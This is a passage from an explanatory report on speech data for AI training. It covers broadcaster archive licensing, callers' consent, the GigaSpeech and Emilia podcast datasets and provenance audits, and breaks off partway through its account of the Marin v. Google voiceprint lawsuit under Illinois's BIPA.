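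Contracts and other people's rights limit what an archive can offer. A post on The Talent Manager, a website for people who work in television, points out that a 1982 contract has no terms on AI training or synthetic presenters, and raises the question of who owns the performance rights in forty-year-old footage. The MPA, which represents British music publishers, wants the BBC to license its archive for AI training only with the explicit consent of the underlying copyright holders. Declercq adds that existing contracts may forbid a broadcaster from passing on even AI-generated material such as transcripts. An archive can filter out whatever it does not control, but filtering costs money and leaves less to sell.

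Publicly funded broadcasters face further limits. Swiss public broadcasters must give access to their archives under certain conditions, provided they respect copyright. EU state aid rules restrict how much publicly funded broadcasters can earn, and often allow them to spend one-off income only on one-off costs. A broadcaster therefore could not safely treat money from a training deal as regular income for making programmes.

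For broadcasters that go ahead, Declercq recommends a contract that makes the developer pay for preparing the data, protects the broadcaster against third-party claims, and states whether the developer may reuse or resell the data and the resulting model. To protect speakers, the contract would also have to name the type of model, since a licence for "AI training" covers both speech recognition and speech synthesis.

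### People who never signed anything

Radio archives include many people who had no contract, such as callers to phone-ins, witnesses to accidents and shoppers interviewed in the street. Unlike an actor, a caller from 1998 has no contract for lawyers to renegotiate, and the station may know only the caller's first name and town.

A broadcaster could therefore clear every copyright in a programme and still have a data protection problem, because both it and the developer need a lawful basis for using a living caller's voice. The special rules for journalism may not help, because selling an archive for AI training is not obviously journalism. It is also hard to inform people when nobody has their addresses. Yet work on archives and AI often focuses on copyright. Open Future's *Publishing Cultural Heritage Data in the Age of AI* (2025) acknowledges that institutions must respect privacy, data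 protection and personality rights whenever they publish material, but sets those duties aside to focus on copyright and related rights.

Bouché and Steketee compare three ways of using a licensed news archive: pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages in the archive when a user asks a question. If someone objects to the use of an interview, a publisher using retrieval can delete it from the searchable collection, and the model can no longer look it up. After pretraining or fine-tuning, the interview has influenced the model's parameters, and the only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the interview.

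Declercq warns that data protection law may require extensive and expensive redaction. Speech is harder to redact than text because a caller's voice can identify them even after their name has been cut, so a developer of speech models would have to remove everything the caller said. The archive would first have to find the caller. Catalogues rarely name people who spoke for twenty seconds, so the archive would have to use software that compares the caller's voice with every other voice it holds. To honour one person's objection, the broadcaster would have to compute speaker embeddings for thousands of people who had not objected, and it would also need a lawful basis for doing so.

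### What developers pay

Few prices are public, and the people who quote them usually have something to sell. Ryan Steelberg is chief executive of Veritone, an American company that prepares and licenses archives for AI training. In The Media Leader's *TV rights owners promised new revenue stream by licensing content*, he says Veritone charges between $1 and $1,000 per hour of video, depending on the application and how well the material is tagged. Veritone passes a share of the revenue to the rights owner, so it profits when broadcasters believe their archives are valuable. The article gives no separate price for radio or other speech, but studio talk may well sell for less, since Steelberg says the most valuable video shows the physical world, as in sport and nature programmes.

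In one case Veritone processed 500,000 hours of video and delivered 26,000, or about 5%. The article does not give separate figures for how much of the rest failed on rights and how much on quality. At the same yield, a million-hour archive would have 52,000 hours to sell, worth between $52,000 and $52 million before Veritone took its share, which is too wide a range for a broadcaster to budget on.

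News publishers have received more definite offers. According to Declercq, OpenAI has signed contracts with Axel Springer, Le Monde, the Financial Times and others, and insiders describe a one-off payment plus an annual fee, adding up to tens of millions of euros over several years. These deals cover newspaper archives and news agency material, so they are a poor guide to the price of speech. Free material on the web lowers prices, though stricter rules on using it could raise them. The UK government plans a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural works, the Creative Content Exchange, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. It might eventually make prices easier to compare.

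Some developers offer services instead of money. In 2019 a European public broadcaster let an AI company train on its archive in return for transcripts. More recently, at least one large technology company has offered to digitise a common type of videotape for public broadcasters for free, although the broadcasters would still have to pay for transport and quality control. Declercq reports that many broadcasters turned down such offers, but at least two accepted. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, wrote a model contract that restricts what the company may do with the data. The contract is hard to enforce because a broadcaster can hardly check whether a company has trained on its tapes, and suing a large technology company is often impractical.

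The offers worried archivists enough that their federation, FIAT/IFTA, published a statement on "free" digitisation, *A Call to Action*. A developer can gain training data from such work. Oxford announced in 2025 that OpenAI would digitise some of the Bodleian Library's texts, and internal documents obtained by The Guardian confirm that the digitised material went into OpenAI's training set, according to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026). The trade may still be worthwhile for an archive with decaying tapes and no budget, because tapes that nobody digitises may become unplayable.

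### Whether a refusal achieves anything

Declercq sets out what public broadcasters should weigh when deciding whether to accept a deal, without recommending either choice. A deal could bring income and political goodwill, especially when the partner is building a national model. But a deal with a controversial company could damage public trust, and AI products trained on an archive could draw audiences away from the journalism that created it. A non-profit partner does not guarantee protection, because non-profit projects can become commercial, as OpenAI did.

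The ethical questions are harder to settle by contract. Old programmes contain the prejudices of their time, which a model trained on them may repeat. Declercq advises broadcasters to tell partners about this bias without accepting legal liability for it, since nobody could clean an entire archive. He also considers exclusive deals incompatible with public service, and thinks it legitimate for an archive to ask what a user intends before releasing material. This is a change from the previous decade, when archivists argued for openness.

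Supporters of licensing reply that a refusal changes little. According to the post on The Talent Manager, developers will train anyway, "just with worse data". Declercq partly agrees and suggests that a model trained on programmes made under democratic oversight may be preferable to one trained on less accountable sources.

Experience at the national library of the Netherlands supports the first half of that warning. The library's website shows newspapers still in copyright, under an agreement with publishers that allows private use and research but not AI training. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, wrote in the discussion that Padilla started that large commercial companies appear to have copied some of these newspapers anyway. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model project, asked what it was allowed to use, respected the restriction, and ended up with less material.

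But Claeyssens argues that the library can put the newspapers online only because publishers trust it to keep to the agreement. If it abandoned the terms, publishers might withdraw, and ordinary readers would lose access. This is a practical reason for a public archive to treat its collection as held in trust. Broadcasters depend in the same way on people who are willing to talk. Someone considering an interview about an illness or a crime might well decline after learning that the station sells its recordings to makers of voice models.

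The argument from worse data also depends on licensed recordings replacing scraped ones, but a developer could use both. Unless the contract requires the developer to stop scraping, a licence gives it better material without removing what it had already scraped.

The effect of a refusal depends on how easily a developer can find similar recordings. English speech is so plentiful online that a developer refused by the BBC would lose quality and historical range but could still find enough English. Recordings of Māori elders are almost irreplaceable, so Te Hiku's refusal has far more effect. But withholding recordings of a small language may also leave its speakers with poor recognisers. Te Hiku could avoid this because it built a recogniser itself. Shah was talking about large language models when he told the Lords that the BBC could not compete with the technology companies. A recogniser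 is much cheaper to build, and Te Hiku trained its first one on about 300 hours of speech.

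## GigaSpeech and Emilia: podcasts turned into open training datasets

A developer who cannot get a licence from a broadcaster can often download a public dataset instead. GigaSpeech, released in 2021 for training speech recognisers, and Emilia, released in 2024 for training speech synthesisers, are large collections of speech from podcasts and online video. Their makers took the recordings from the web, and the papers introducing them do not mention asking podcasters or anyone who speaks on the programmes for permission.

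### What the datasets contain

GigaSpeech comes from SpeechColab, a group of researchers at universities and companies in China and the United States. They chose 24 categories, such as comedy, crime and news, and looked for recordings that already had text written by people. *GigaSpeech* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2021) describes downloading about 40,000 hours of podcasts with transcripts, YouTube videos with captions, and audiobooks. Software matched the text to the sound, cut both into pieces shorter than 20 seconds and discarded pieces with too many apparent errors. The main training set has 10,000 hours: 3,499 from podcasts, 3,846 from YouTube and 2,655 from audiobooks.

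The researchers could use only podcasts that had transcripts, which podcasters often publish for deaf listeners.

Emilia's makers, led by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had no such limit, because they used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the audio. The first paper on the dataset, *Emilia* (2024), describes 101,654 hours of talk shows, interviews, debates, sports commentary and audiobooks, but does not name the platforms or programmes. English and Chinese make up about 95% of the total.

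| | GigaSpeech | Emilia (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Speech recognition | Speech synthesis |
| Sources | Podcasts, YouTube, audiobooks | Video platforms and podcasts |
| Hours | 10,000 with transcripts | 101,654 |
| Languages | English | English, Chinese, German, French, Japanese, Korean |
| Permitted use | Non-commercial research and education | Non-commercial research and education |
| Copyright in the audio | Makers state that they do not own it | Makers state that they do not own it |
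| Consent of speakers | Paper describes none | Paper describes none |
| Removal at a speaker's request | No procedure in the terms | No procedure in the terms |

SpeechColab's terms of access and the *Emilia Dataset Terms of Access* are almost identical. Under both, researchers take full responsibility for how they use the data and agree to defend the makers against legal claims, including claims over copyrighted audio. Under one version of Emilia's terms, researchers agree to indemnify the makers of WenetSpeech, an earlier Chinese dataset, so Emilia's makers evidently copied the text. These agreements divide the legal risk between makers and researchers, but speakers are not parties to them and get no right to object.

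GigaSpeech's terms do not limit it to speech recognition. *Emilia* (He, Shang et al., 2025), an extended paper on the newer dataset, lists GigaSpeech among datasets for speech synthesis but rates its sound quality well below that of studio recordings.

### Why developers want podcasts

Before Emilia, most large public speech synthesis datasets came from audiobooks. Volunteers made many of those recordings for LibriVox, a project whose readers let anyone reuse their work. Audiobook readers speak evenly and rarely hesitate, so models trained on their recordings sound stiff in conversation.

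Haorui He and colleagues trained VoiceBox and another model twice, once on 46,000 hours of Emilia's English and once on 45,000 hours of English audiobooks. When VoiceBox cloned people who were speaking spontaneously, its similarity score was 0.601 after training on Emilia and 0.528 after training on audiobooks. When it cloned people reading aloud, the audiobooks gave the better result, 0.625 against 0.585. Podcasts therefore help most with spontaneous speech, the kind that presenters and guests produce.

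The same researchers also trained VoiceBox on different amounts of English speech. Its score for spontaneous speech rose from 0.422 with 5,000 hours to 0.612 with 134,000, but most of the gain came early, and progress levelled off at around 100,000 hours. By that estimate, podcasters could withhold a quarter of the 134,000 hours with little effect on the score.

### Larger successors

He et al. more than doubled Emilia in 2025, to about 216,000 hours, and called the result Emilia-Large. Most of the new material, Emilia-YODAS, comes from YODAS2, a collection of YouTube videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. The paper's list of limitations covers imperfect separation of speakers, the length of clips and the small number of languages, but not consent or removal. The 2026 documentation for Emilia2 does address consent.

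In 2024, SpeechColab followed GigaSpeech with GigaSpeech 2, which has 30,000 hours of YouTube audio in Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese, according to VoxKitchen's *GigaSpeech 2*. SpeechColab again states that it does not own the copyright in the audio. In 2025, MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, released an even larger dataset. Kowatek's *MLCommons and Hugging Face team up to release massive speech data set* reports that it has more than a million hours in at least 89 languages.

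Other developers can build similar datasets because Emilia's makers published their software. *Emilia malay* describes a Malaysian project that ran the software on 68,800 hours of YouTube recordings of Malay dialects. The project had obtained about 8,100 usable hours and was still processing the recordings. The dataset's maker claims no rights in the videos and cites fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

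### From ten hours of podcast to training clips

Emilia's software, Emilia-Pipe, starts with downloaded files and converts them all to the same format and a similar volume. It then works through five further steps without anyone having to listen:

1. **Separation of music.** A model trained to isolate voices removes jingles, background music and some noise. The recording stays the same length.
2. **Splitting by speaker.** Software computes speaker embeddings for stretches of speech and groups similar ones together, to work out who speaks when. This is called diarisation.
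3. **Segmentation.** A speech detector finds where people are talking and assembles clips of 3 to 30 seconds, each with one speaker.
4. **Transcription.** Whisper writes down the words and identifies the language.
5. **Quality filtering.** The software discards clips if Whisper is less than 80% confident that the language is one of the six, or if the estimated sound quality is below 3 on a five-point scale. It also discards clips with an unusual speaking rate for that recording, which can be a sign of a bad transcript.

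Haorui He and colleagues measured how much of a random 667-hour sample remained after each step. The table applies their percentages to ten hours of podcast audio.

| After this step | Share kept | Hours left | Number of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and conversion | 100% | 10.0 | – |
| Separation of music | 100% | 10.0 | – |
| Splitting by speaker | 77% | 7.7 | 6,500 |
| Segmentation | 78% | 7.8 | 3,100 |
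| Transcription | 66% | 6.6 | 2,600 |
| Quality filtering | 39% | 3.9 | 1,400 |

The total rises slightly at segmentation, probably because the software joins neighbouring pieces and keeps the short pauses between them. A server with eight graphics cards would process ten hours of audio in less than four minutes at the speed the researchers report.

A real podcast could give quite a different result, because the sample mixed many kinds of recording. An earlier test in the 2024 paper kept only 29% of the audio, and the Malaysian project kept 22 of 325 hours of classic films. Haorui He and colleagues lowered the quality threshold to 2.4 for the new material in Emilia-Large, which let more audio through.

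The quality filter causes the largest loss. Because it removes poor recordings, professional broadcasters with good microphones are more likely to end up in the finished dataset than listeners calling in on bad lines. The clips are 3 to 30 seconds long, the same range that Voxtral accepts for reference clips. Anyone who downloads Emilia gets millions of clean, single-speaker recordings that they can use to train a cloning model or give to an existing one to imitate.

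### Where source information disappears

GigaSpeech's metadata, the descriptive file that comes with the audio, includes a web address for each original recording. A podcaster could search that file for an episode, but a guest would have a harder time because the first release had no information about speakers. Chen and colleagues planned to add some so that others could use the dataset for speaker identification. That would have made a guest's recordings easier to find, both for the guest and for anyone else.

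Emilia's clips come with less information. The sample records on the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Emilia*, include an identifier, a file name, a transcript, a duration, a speaker number, a language and a quality score, but have no field for the programme's title, web address or date.

Emilia's makers did have the addresses, and used them with hashtags and other descriptions to sort the recordings by genre. They classed 13% as talk, 2.8% as news and 0.9% as interviews. The page also mentions a list of addresses for people who want to rebuild the dataset, but the sample records do not link clips to addresses on it. Diarisation also works on one recording at a time, and the papers describe no step that matches voices between recordings, so a weekly presenter probably appears under hundreds of different speaker numbers.

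More information disappears when developers train models on the clips. The developers of F5-TTS, the cloning model that Lee and colleagues tested, trained it on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech from Emilia, and released its parameters for non-commercial use because of that dataset. Other developers have since fine-tuned it for languages including Finnish, French and Hindi. A podcaster who finds the Finnish version can trace it to F5-TTS, then to Emilia and its list of addresses, but cannot easily tell which parts of an episode passed the filter.

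Derived datasets also add steps between the original recording and the model. The *Dataset Card for NeuCodec Emilia-YODAS* describes 30.6 million English clips already converted to acoustic tokens, which a developer can use to train a voice-cloning model without opening an audio file. The speech passed from YouTube channels to YODAS2, then to Emilia-YODAS, and then to the token version. That version has fields for the transcript, speaker number and sound quality, but none for the uploader or the original video's licence.

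Licence terms can get lost in the same way. The developers of OmniVoice, another open-weight speech model trained on Emilia, released it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A Hugging Face user, vquilonr, questioned the licence in a post titled *How this can be Apache-2.0 if it used Emilia as dataset*. The developers thanked the user and changed the licence to a non-commercial one. Anyone who had downloaded the model before the change had received it with permission to sell products based on it.

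### Why a dataset's licence does not settle the rights

A licence can only grant rights that the licensor holds. Emilia's makers state that the copyright in the recordings remains with the original owners, so they cannot give permission on a podcaster's behalf. Their licence can cover only what they added, such as the selection and annotations, if the law protects those. A researcher who follows the licence may still need the podcaster's permission or a copyright exception.

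A dataset's licence label can also contradict its terms. The Emilia page carried a general CC BY 4.0 label, a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, but its notes limited the original dataset to non-commercial use. VoxKitchen describes a similar conflict in GigaSpeech 2, which has an Apache 2.0 label but terms of access that allow only non-commercial research and education. Software that sorts datasets by label would class both as free for commercial use.

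Emilia-YODAS has a stronger basis because the uploaders chose a licence that permits reuse. In *AI model traning*, the user florent-martineau asked about a paid text-to-speech service, and Emilia's makers replied that this part of the dataset should be fine for commercial use. But an uploader may not own everything in a video, and YouTube's terms restrict outside downloading regardless of the licence.

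The speaker's rights are a further problem. In *Request to use Emilia-Yodas voice*, a user asked to use one voice from the dataset as the reference voice for a service that might make money and produce videos for a YouTube channel. The dataset's makers answered that CC BY 4.0 allows commercial use if the user follows its terms, which may include giving credit. That licence covers copyright but not publicity or privacy rights, apart from a limited waiver of any that the licensor holds, and here the licensor was neither the uploader nor the speaker. Someone interviewed on another person's channel had not given permission for their voice to be used for a synthetic presenter.

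### Audits of speech datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined 95 speech recognition datasets containing about 775,000 hours of audio. Specialists traced each dataset through papers and websites to its original sources, and compared its licence with the terms of those sources. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14% of the datasets had no licence or statement of intended use.

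Misleading licences were a bigger problem than missing ones. Non-commercial licences covered only 26% of the hours, but 78% had at least one source with a non-commercial restriction. For 55% of the hours, the dataset's licence was permissive or missing even though a source was restricted, so a developer who checked only that licence would miss the restriction. YouTube supplied 69% of the audio.

That audit dealt with the terms set by owners and platforms, while *TEDI*, a 2025 study by Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues at Sony AI, looked for consent. It checked the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices against a list of 143 points grouped into categories. A dataset passed the consent category if its documentation addressed any one of nine points, such as whether the people recorded had agreed. Even by this generous standard, consent and privacy were almost entirely missing from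 the documentation of scraped datasets and of datasets derived from older ones. These two groups made up 55% of the collection. Very few datasets of any kind had a process for removing a record.

Missing documentation does not prove that nobody consented, and a dataset could pass the test with a single unsupported sentence. But a developer who wants to respect consent has only the documentation to go by. Hutiri and colleagues also found that scraped data dominates among datasets of more than 1,000 hours, with some exceptions. Mozilla's Common Voice has more than 30,000 hours from volunteers who read sentences aloud. Large datasets can therefore be built with willing speakers, although read sentences are no substitute for the spontaneous speech that makes podcasts attractive.

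*Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) identified 175 audio datasets used in research papers from May 2023 to May 2024. Two of the researchers independently judged how the makers had collected each dataset and whether it probably infringed copyright. They classed 24% of the 80 speech datasets as scraped and, as a cautious estimate, 20% as probably infringing. These shares are lower than those of Longpre and colleagues partly because a ten-hour studio dataset counts as much as one with 10,000 hours. Infringement is also a stricter test than a conflict between licences.

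All three audits contain little information about companies' private data. The papers that Agnew and colleagues reviewed used 77 proprietary datasets, and their creators had not released 61 of them. The team built a website where people can search several of the best-known public datasets for their own work. A podcaster can now check some datasets in minutes, but only if their creators have published them.

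### Broadcasters' programmes: audio and subtitles

Agnew and colleagues also examined nine widely used datasets in detail, including GigaSpeech. Its podcasts include *99% Invisible*, an American programme about design, and programmes from Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. Many of the podcasts' own licences forbid commercial use. GigaSpeech contains their audio, so a model trained on it learns from the presenters' voices.

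AI developers have also used text from broadcasts without the audio. In 2024 The Atlantic revealed that they had trained text models on subtitles from more than 138,000 films and television episodes. The subtitles came from OpenSubtitles, a website where people share subtitle files from discs and streaming services. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) searched the same data for journalism and found 111 episodes of the BBC's *Panorama*, the oldest from 1964, and 19 of *Frontline*, an investigative series on the American public broadcaster PBS. Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the companies that had used the data. The BBC responded that training on its content without permission breaches its terms of service and is "not in the public interest".

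Subtitles can still be useful for training speech models if a developer also has the programmes and pairs the two, as the Norwegian and Swedish libraries did. The investigation found no such pairing, so it is evidence that companies copied the scripts of broadcast journalism, but not that they trained models to speak like its presenters.

### What happened when Spotify withdrew its dataset

Spotify already carried podcasts, so it did not have to scrape them. *The Spotify Podcast Dataset* (Clifton, Pappu and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Spotify researchers, introduced about 100,000 episodes with automatic transcripts. Spotify says on the dataset's website that it chose episodes at random from its catalogue, including both professional shows and ones that people had published from a phone. It mentions no step at which podcasters could agree or refuse. In 2022, Spotify added a second part with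 123,054 episodes in Portuguese, containing more than 76,000 hours of speech.

Spotify controlled access more tightly than many dataset makers did. Researchers could use the data only for non-commercial purposes. To get a download link, they needed an academic affiliation or a record of relevant publications, and they had to sign an agreement. Spotify therefore knew who had received the episodes, but the podcasters did not.

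In December 2023 Spotify stopped giving access. It cited "shifting priorities" and did not mention podcasters' consent. According to Agnew and colleagues, this was part of a trend in which companies closed off large audio collections as the data became valuable for training generative models.

The withdrawal stopped new researchers from getting the recordings through Spotify, but it did not by itself delete copies that others had already downloaded. Deleting those copies would require a duty in the signed agreement and some way to enforce it. Agnew and colleagues included the dataset among those they collected from papers of 2023 and 2024, but left it out of their closer inspection because they could no longer get access. Closing the dataset thus made it harder for podcasters to learn whether their episodes were in it.

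Withdrawing GigaSpeech or Emilia would probably achieve less. Their terms let the makers end a researcher's access at any time, but do not require the researcher to delete anything. GigaSpeech offers both web addresses and prepared audio files, so a podcaster who takes an episode offline breaks the link but leaves the prepared copy intact. Emilia distributes its audio clips through Hugging Face and the Chinese site OpenDataLab, and other developers have made their own versions, such as the one in acoustic tokens. Each of these copies would have to be removed separately.

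Withdrawal does not affect models already trained on a dataset. A podcaster also cannot easily show that a particular model was trained on an episode. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found that tests on single recordings were unreliable, but that tests on a larger collection could give statistically significant evidence. *AudioTrace* (2026) still reports limited reliability for individual recordings. A presenter with hundreds of episodes therefore has a better chance of proving that a model used their recordings than a guest who appeared once.

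## Marin v. Google: broadcasters sue over voiceprints in training data

Podcasters cannot search a large company's private training data for their episodes. In May 2026 a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions, which are suits on behalf of everyone in a similar position, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. The defendants are Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung.

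Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators allege that Google trained speech synthesis models on their voices without asking them. Their suit also names Google's parent company, so its formal title is *Marin v. Alphabet*. The products at issue include Gemini Live, a spoken assistant, and NotebookLM, which can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. Of the plaintiffs, Carol Marin has reported for television, mostly from Chicago, for five decades, and Philip Rogers covered the city's news for four. Yohance Lacour, Alison Flowers and Robin Amer make investigative podcasts, and Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif narrate audiobooks.

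The seven plaintiffs base their main claim on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which gives them a right that stays with the speaker. They do not sue for copyright infringement, which their stations or publishers would usually pursue. Capitol News Illinois reports that BIPA has led to thousands of lawsuits, and that most of the settlement money came from employers who collected workers' fingerprints with time clocks.

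### What Illinois requires before a company collects a voiceprint

BIPA took effect in 2008 and protects "biometric identifiers" such as fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. Before a private company collects one, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release. The release has to come from the person whose voice it is, so a television station can't sign for someone it interviewed.

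General terms of service may not be specific enough. Amazon told Alexa users that its Voice ID feature would learn their voices and recognise them. *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed*, by the American law firm Duane Morris, describes a ruling that this might not satisfy BIPA, because Amazon had not told users it was collecting a voiceprint. The judge thought it "a close call" and let the claim go ahead.

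The law also requires a company to publish a schedule for destroying the data it has collected and to protect that data with reasonable care. The company may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and may disclose it only in certain circumstances. Loevy & Loevy, the law firm representing the plaintiffs, accuses Google of breaking all of these rules.

BIPA does not define a voiceprint, though. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, an analysis by the privacy compliance company Kaamel, points out that the law also doesn't specify when ordinary processing of a recording becomes voiceprint collection. A developer who trains on speech without creating a voiceprint needs no release under BIPA.

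The law also has limited geographical reach. The proposed class covers people whose recordings were made or produced in Illinois. The plaintiffs argue that their voiceprints originated there because they spoke there, though Google may have done the training elsewhere. A Norwegian presenter whose voice was in the same training data would have no obvious claim.

### What a class could recover

A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan of an employee's fingerprint was a separate violation, which greatly increased the possible damages. The state changed the law in 2024 so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can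 recover at most once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient.

The Marin plaintiffs accept that damages are per person, citing *Clay v. Union Pacific*, an April 2026 federal appeals ruling that interpreted the amendment. But they argue that each person can recover separately under each of five BIPA provisions.

Suppose the class had 10,000 members, and Google had trained on 50 recordings of each.

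| Way of counting | Negligent ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Once per person, for collection only | $10 million | $50 million |
| Once per person under each of five provisions | $50 million | $250 million |
| Once per recording, as if the 2024 limit did not exist | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

Under the amended law, someone who phoned a radio station once would have the same claim as a presenter with thousands of programmes. The proposed class includes callers, witnesses and interviewees, whom archive contracts usually leave out. Loevy & Loevy estimate that the class has hundreds of thousands of members. With 200,000 members, the first row of the table would become $200 million to $1 billion. A judge could award less, because the Illinois Supreme Court also described BIPA damages as discretionary.

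Judges have certified large classes in cases about voice data before. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) discusses one with about 1.18 million Alexa users. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) describes a class of Apple Siri users, certified by an Illinois judge in January 2026, that could number in the millions. Amazon and Apple can start looking for class members in their user accounts, but Google has no such list of people who appear in other people's recordings. The Marin plaintiffs suggest using Google's training records, then running speaker-identification software on the audio. That would mean computing voiceprints for everyone in the data, as it does when an archive searches for one caller.

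### What is documented and what the plaintiffs infer

Google has not published a list of the recordings it used. The plaintiffs therefore make their central claims "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for facts a client believes but cannot yet prove. The table separates those claims from what Google or others have made public.

| Subject | On the public record | Alleged on information and belief |
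|---|---|---|
| Amount of speech | Google pretrained a dialogue model on "hundreds of thousands of hours" | The speakers numbered in the tens of thousands or more |
| Sources | Google has not named them | They included the plaintiffs' recordings |
| Acoustic tokens | Google's researchers wrote that tokens capture "speaker characteristics" | Google used the same method for its commercial products |
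| Voiceprints | Google's cloning service makes a "voice cloning key" from a short clip | Google's models contain the plaintiffs' voiceprints |
| Synthetic voices | Google sells them | Some imitate the plaintiffs |

The plaintiffs' recordings were easy to find. Marin's work includes thousands of hours of clear, studio-quality speech, much of it available under her name from Chicago stations, YouTube and Media Burn, a non-profit video archive. Dorcus has narrated more than 200 audiobooks, some of which Google distributes. The plaintiffs argue that Google's technical documents describe such long recordings of one speaker as ideal training material. This makes it plausible that Google used their recordings, but it would be equally plausible for thousands of other presenters and narrators.

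The plaintiffs also cite an April 2024 New York Times article, which reported that Google knew OpenAI was collecting speech from YouTube and did not object because Google was doing the same. The article said both companies transcribed videos to get text for their language models. It is good evidence that Google used YouTube videos for training, but not that it trained speech synthesisers on their sound.

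The contrast with Google's treatment of hired voices is better documented. Google requires recorded consent for voice cloning, and the plaintiffs argue that this shows the company knew consent was necessary. They make a similar argument in Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), citing Meta's voice contracts with actors including Awkwafina and Judi Dench. But a company could reasonably think it needs permission to imitate a particular actor and not to pretrain on recordings of thousands of people.

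### Whether Google used the plaintiffs' recordings

Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss the suits against them in late July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In Marin, Google objects that the plaintiffs don't identify any recording that entered its training data. According to Kaamel, Google reasons that a recording being online doesn't show that Google used it, and that a model's ability to produce natural speech doesn't show whose speech it learned from. Meta also argues that the claims against it are speculation.

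A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers whether one could reasonably infer from them that the company broke the law. The plaintiffs do not have to prove those claims until after discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The Marin plaintiffs say that only Google has the download logs and lists of training files that could settle the matter.

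Both sides have a serious point. A developer could avoid most suits by keeping its sources secret if plaintiffs had to name the recordings at the outset, but if having audio online were enough to sue, almost anyone with a podcast could take almost any developer of speech models to court and demand its records.

Google has already won part of a copyright case on similar grounds. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed claims about ten of its AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports. The judge did not dismiss claims about Gemini, Google's main model, on that ground. The judge also removed Alphabet from the case, which may be why the Marin complaint has so many pages on Alphabet's control over Google's research.

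A good imitation of Marin made by a Google model from a clip of her voice would be very weak evidence that her programmes were in the training data, because a model can clone the voices of people it never trained on. An imitation made without a clip would be stronger evidence, but the plaintiffs don't give an example of one.

Judge April Perry, who is hearing the Google case, does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. Judge Steven Seeger is hearing both the Meta case and the suit against ElevenLabs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026). The two judges could reach different conclusions on nearly identical claims.

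### Whether acoustic tokens are voiceprints

Even if Google trained on Marin's broadcasts, she would still have to show that it collected her voiceprint. Loevy & Loevy base this part of the case on Google's research. Google's neural codec, SoundStream, turns recordings into acoustic tokens, and AudioLM, a language model for audio, learns to predict them. The plaintiffs argue that these tokens capture what makes a voice distinctive and that training stores this information in the model's parameters.

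The plaintiffs also point to Google's voice cloning service, which turns as little as ten seconds of speech into a voice cloning key. Google's documentation calls this key "a text-string representation of your voice data". The plaintiffs argue that anything sufficient to clone a voice is a voiceprint in the ordinary sense of the word.

Google has responded at length to a similar legal theory in another case, *Kogon v. Google*. In March 2026, musicians represented by the same law firm sued over Lyria 3, a model that generates music. They had put their own songs on YouTube, and their claims include copyright infringement as well as breaches of BIPA. Google's brief in *Kogon* shows how the company interprets BIPA, but it does not describe how Google trained the speech models at issue in *Marin*.

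In that brief, Google (2026) argues that a voiceprint must measure the features of one person's voice in a way that distinguishes it from other voices and can identify the speaker. By the musicians' own account, Google removed the artists' names, cut the recordings into tokens and trained on them all together. Google says that no step isolated anybody's voice. It also cites an earlier decision in which Sunil Harjani, the judge in Kogon, dismissed a BIPA claim about software that computes a code for each photograph. Harjani dismissed it because a code for a whole picture does not necessarily measure the faces in it.

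The comparison suits acoustic tokens well because a sequence of them, like an MP3 file, represents everything in a clip, including the words, the room and the background noise. Someone could clone a voice from either. If that made a file a voiceprint, nearly every digital recording of speech would be one, and a radio station in Chicago would need a written release from each caller just to keep its archive.

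Speaker embeddings are a better candidate for a voiceprint, because they distinguish one speaker from another. Developers may compute them when they prepare training data, as Emilia's makers did. The Marin plaintiffs include embeddings in their definition of a voiceprint, but do not show that Google computed any for its pretraining data. Records that Google did so would probably help them more than the papers on tokens.

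Google has accepted that a model can extract a voiceprint in at least one setting. In the privacy notice for ProducerAI, its music service, Google warns users that models "may extract a biometric voiceprint" from vocals they upload. The company replies that the notice applies only to those uploads, not to the musicians' recordings.

Google released the parameters of Magenta RealTime, a relative of its Lyria models, and argues in Kogon that the musicians have not found a single voiceprint in them. This argument is less convincing because Magenta RealTime produces mostly instrumental music, which makes it weak evidence of what a speech synthesiser retains. A voice could also influence the parameters without occupying an identifiable place among them.

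### Whether the ability to identify someone is enough

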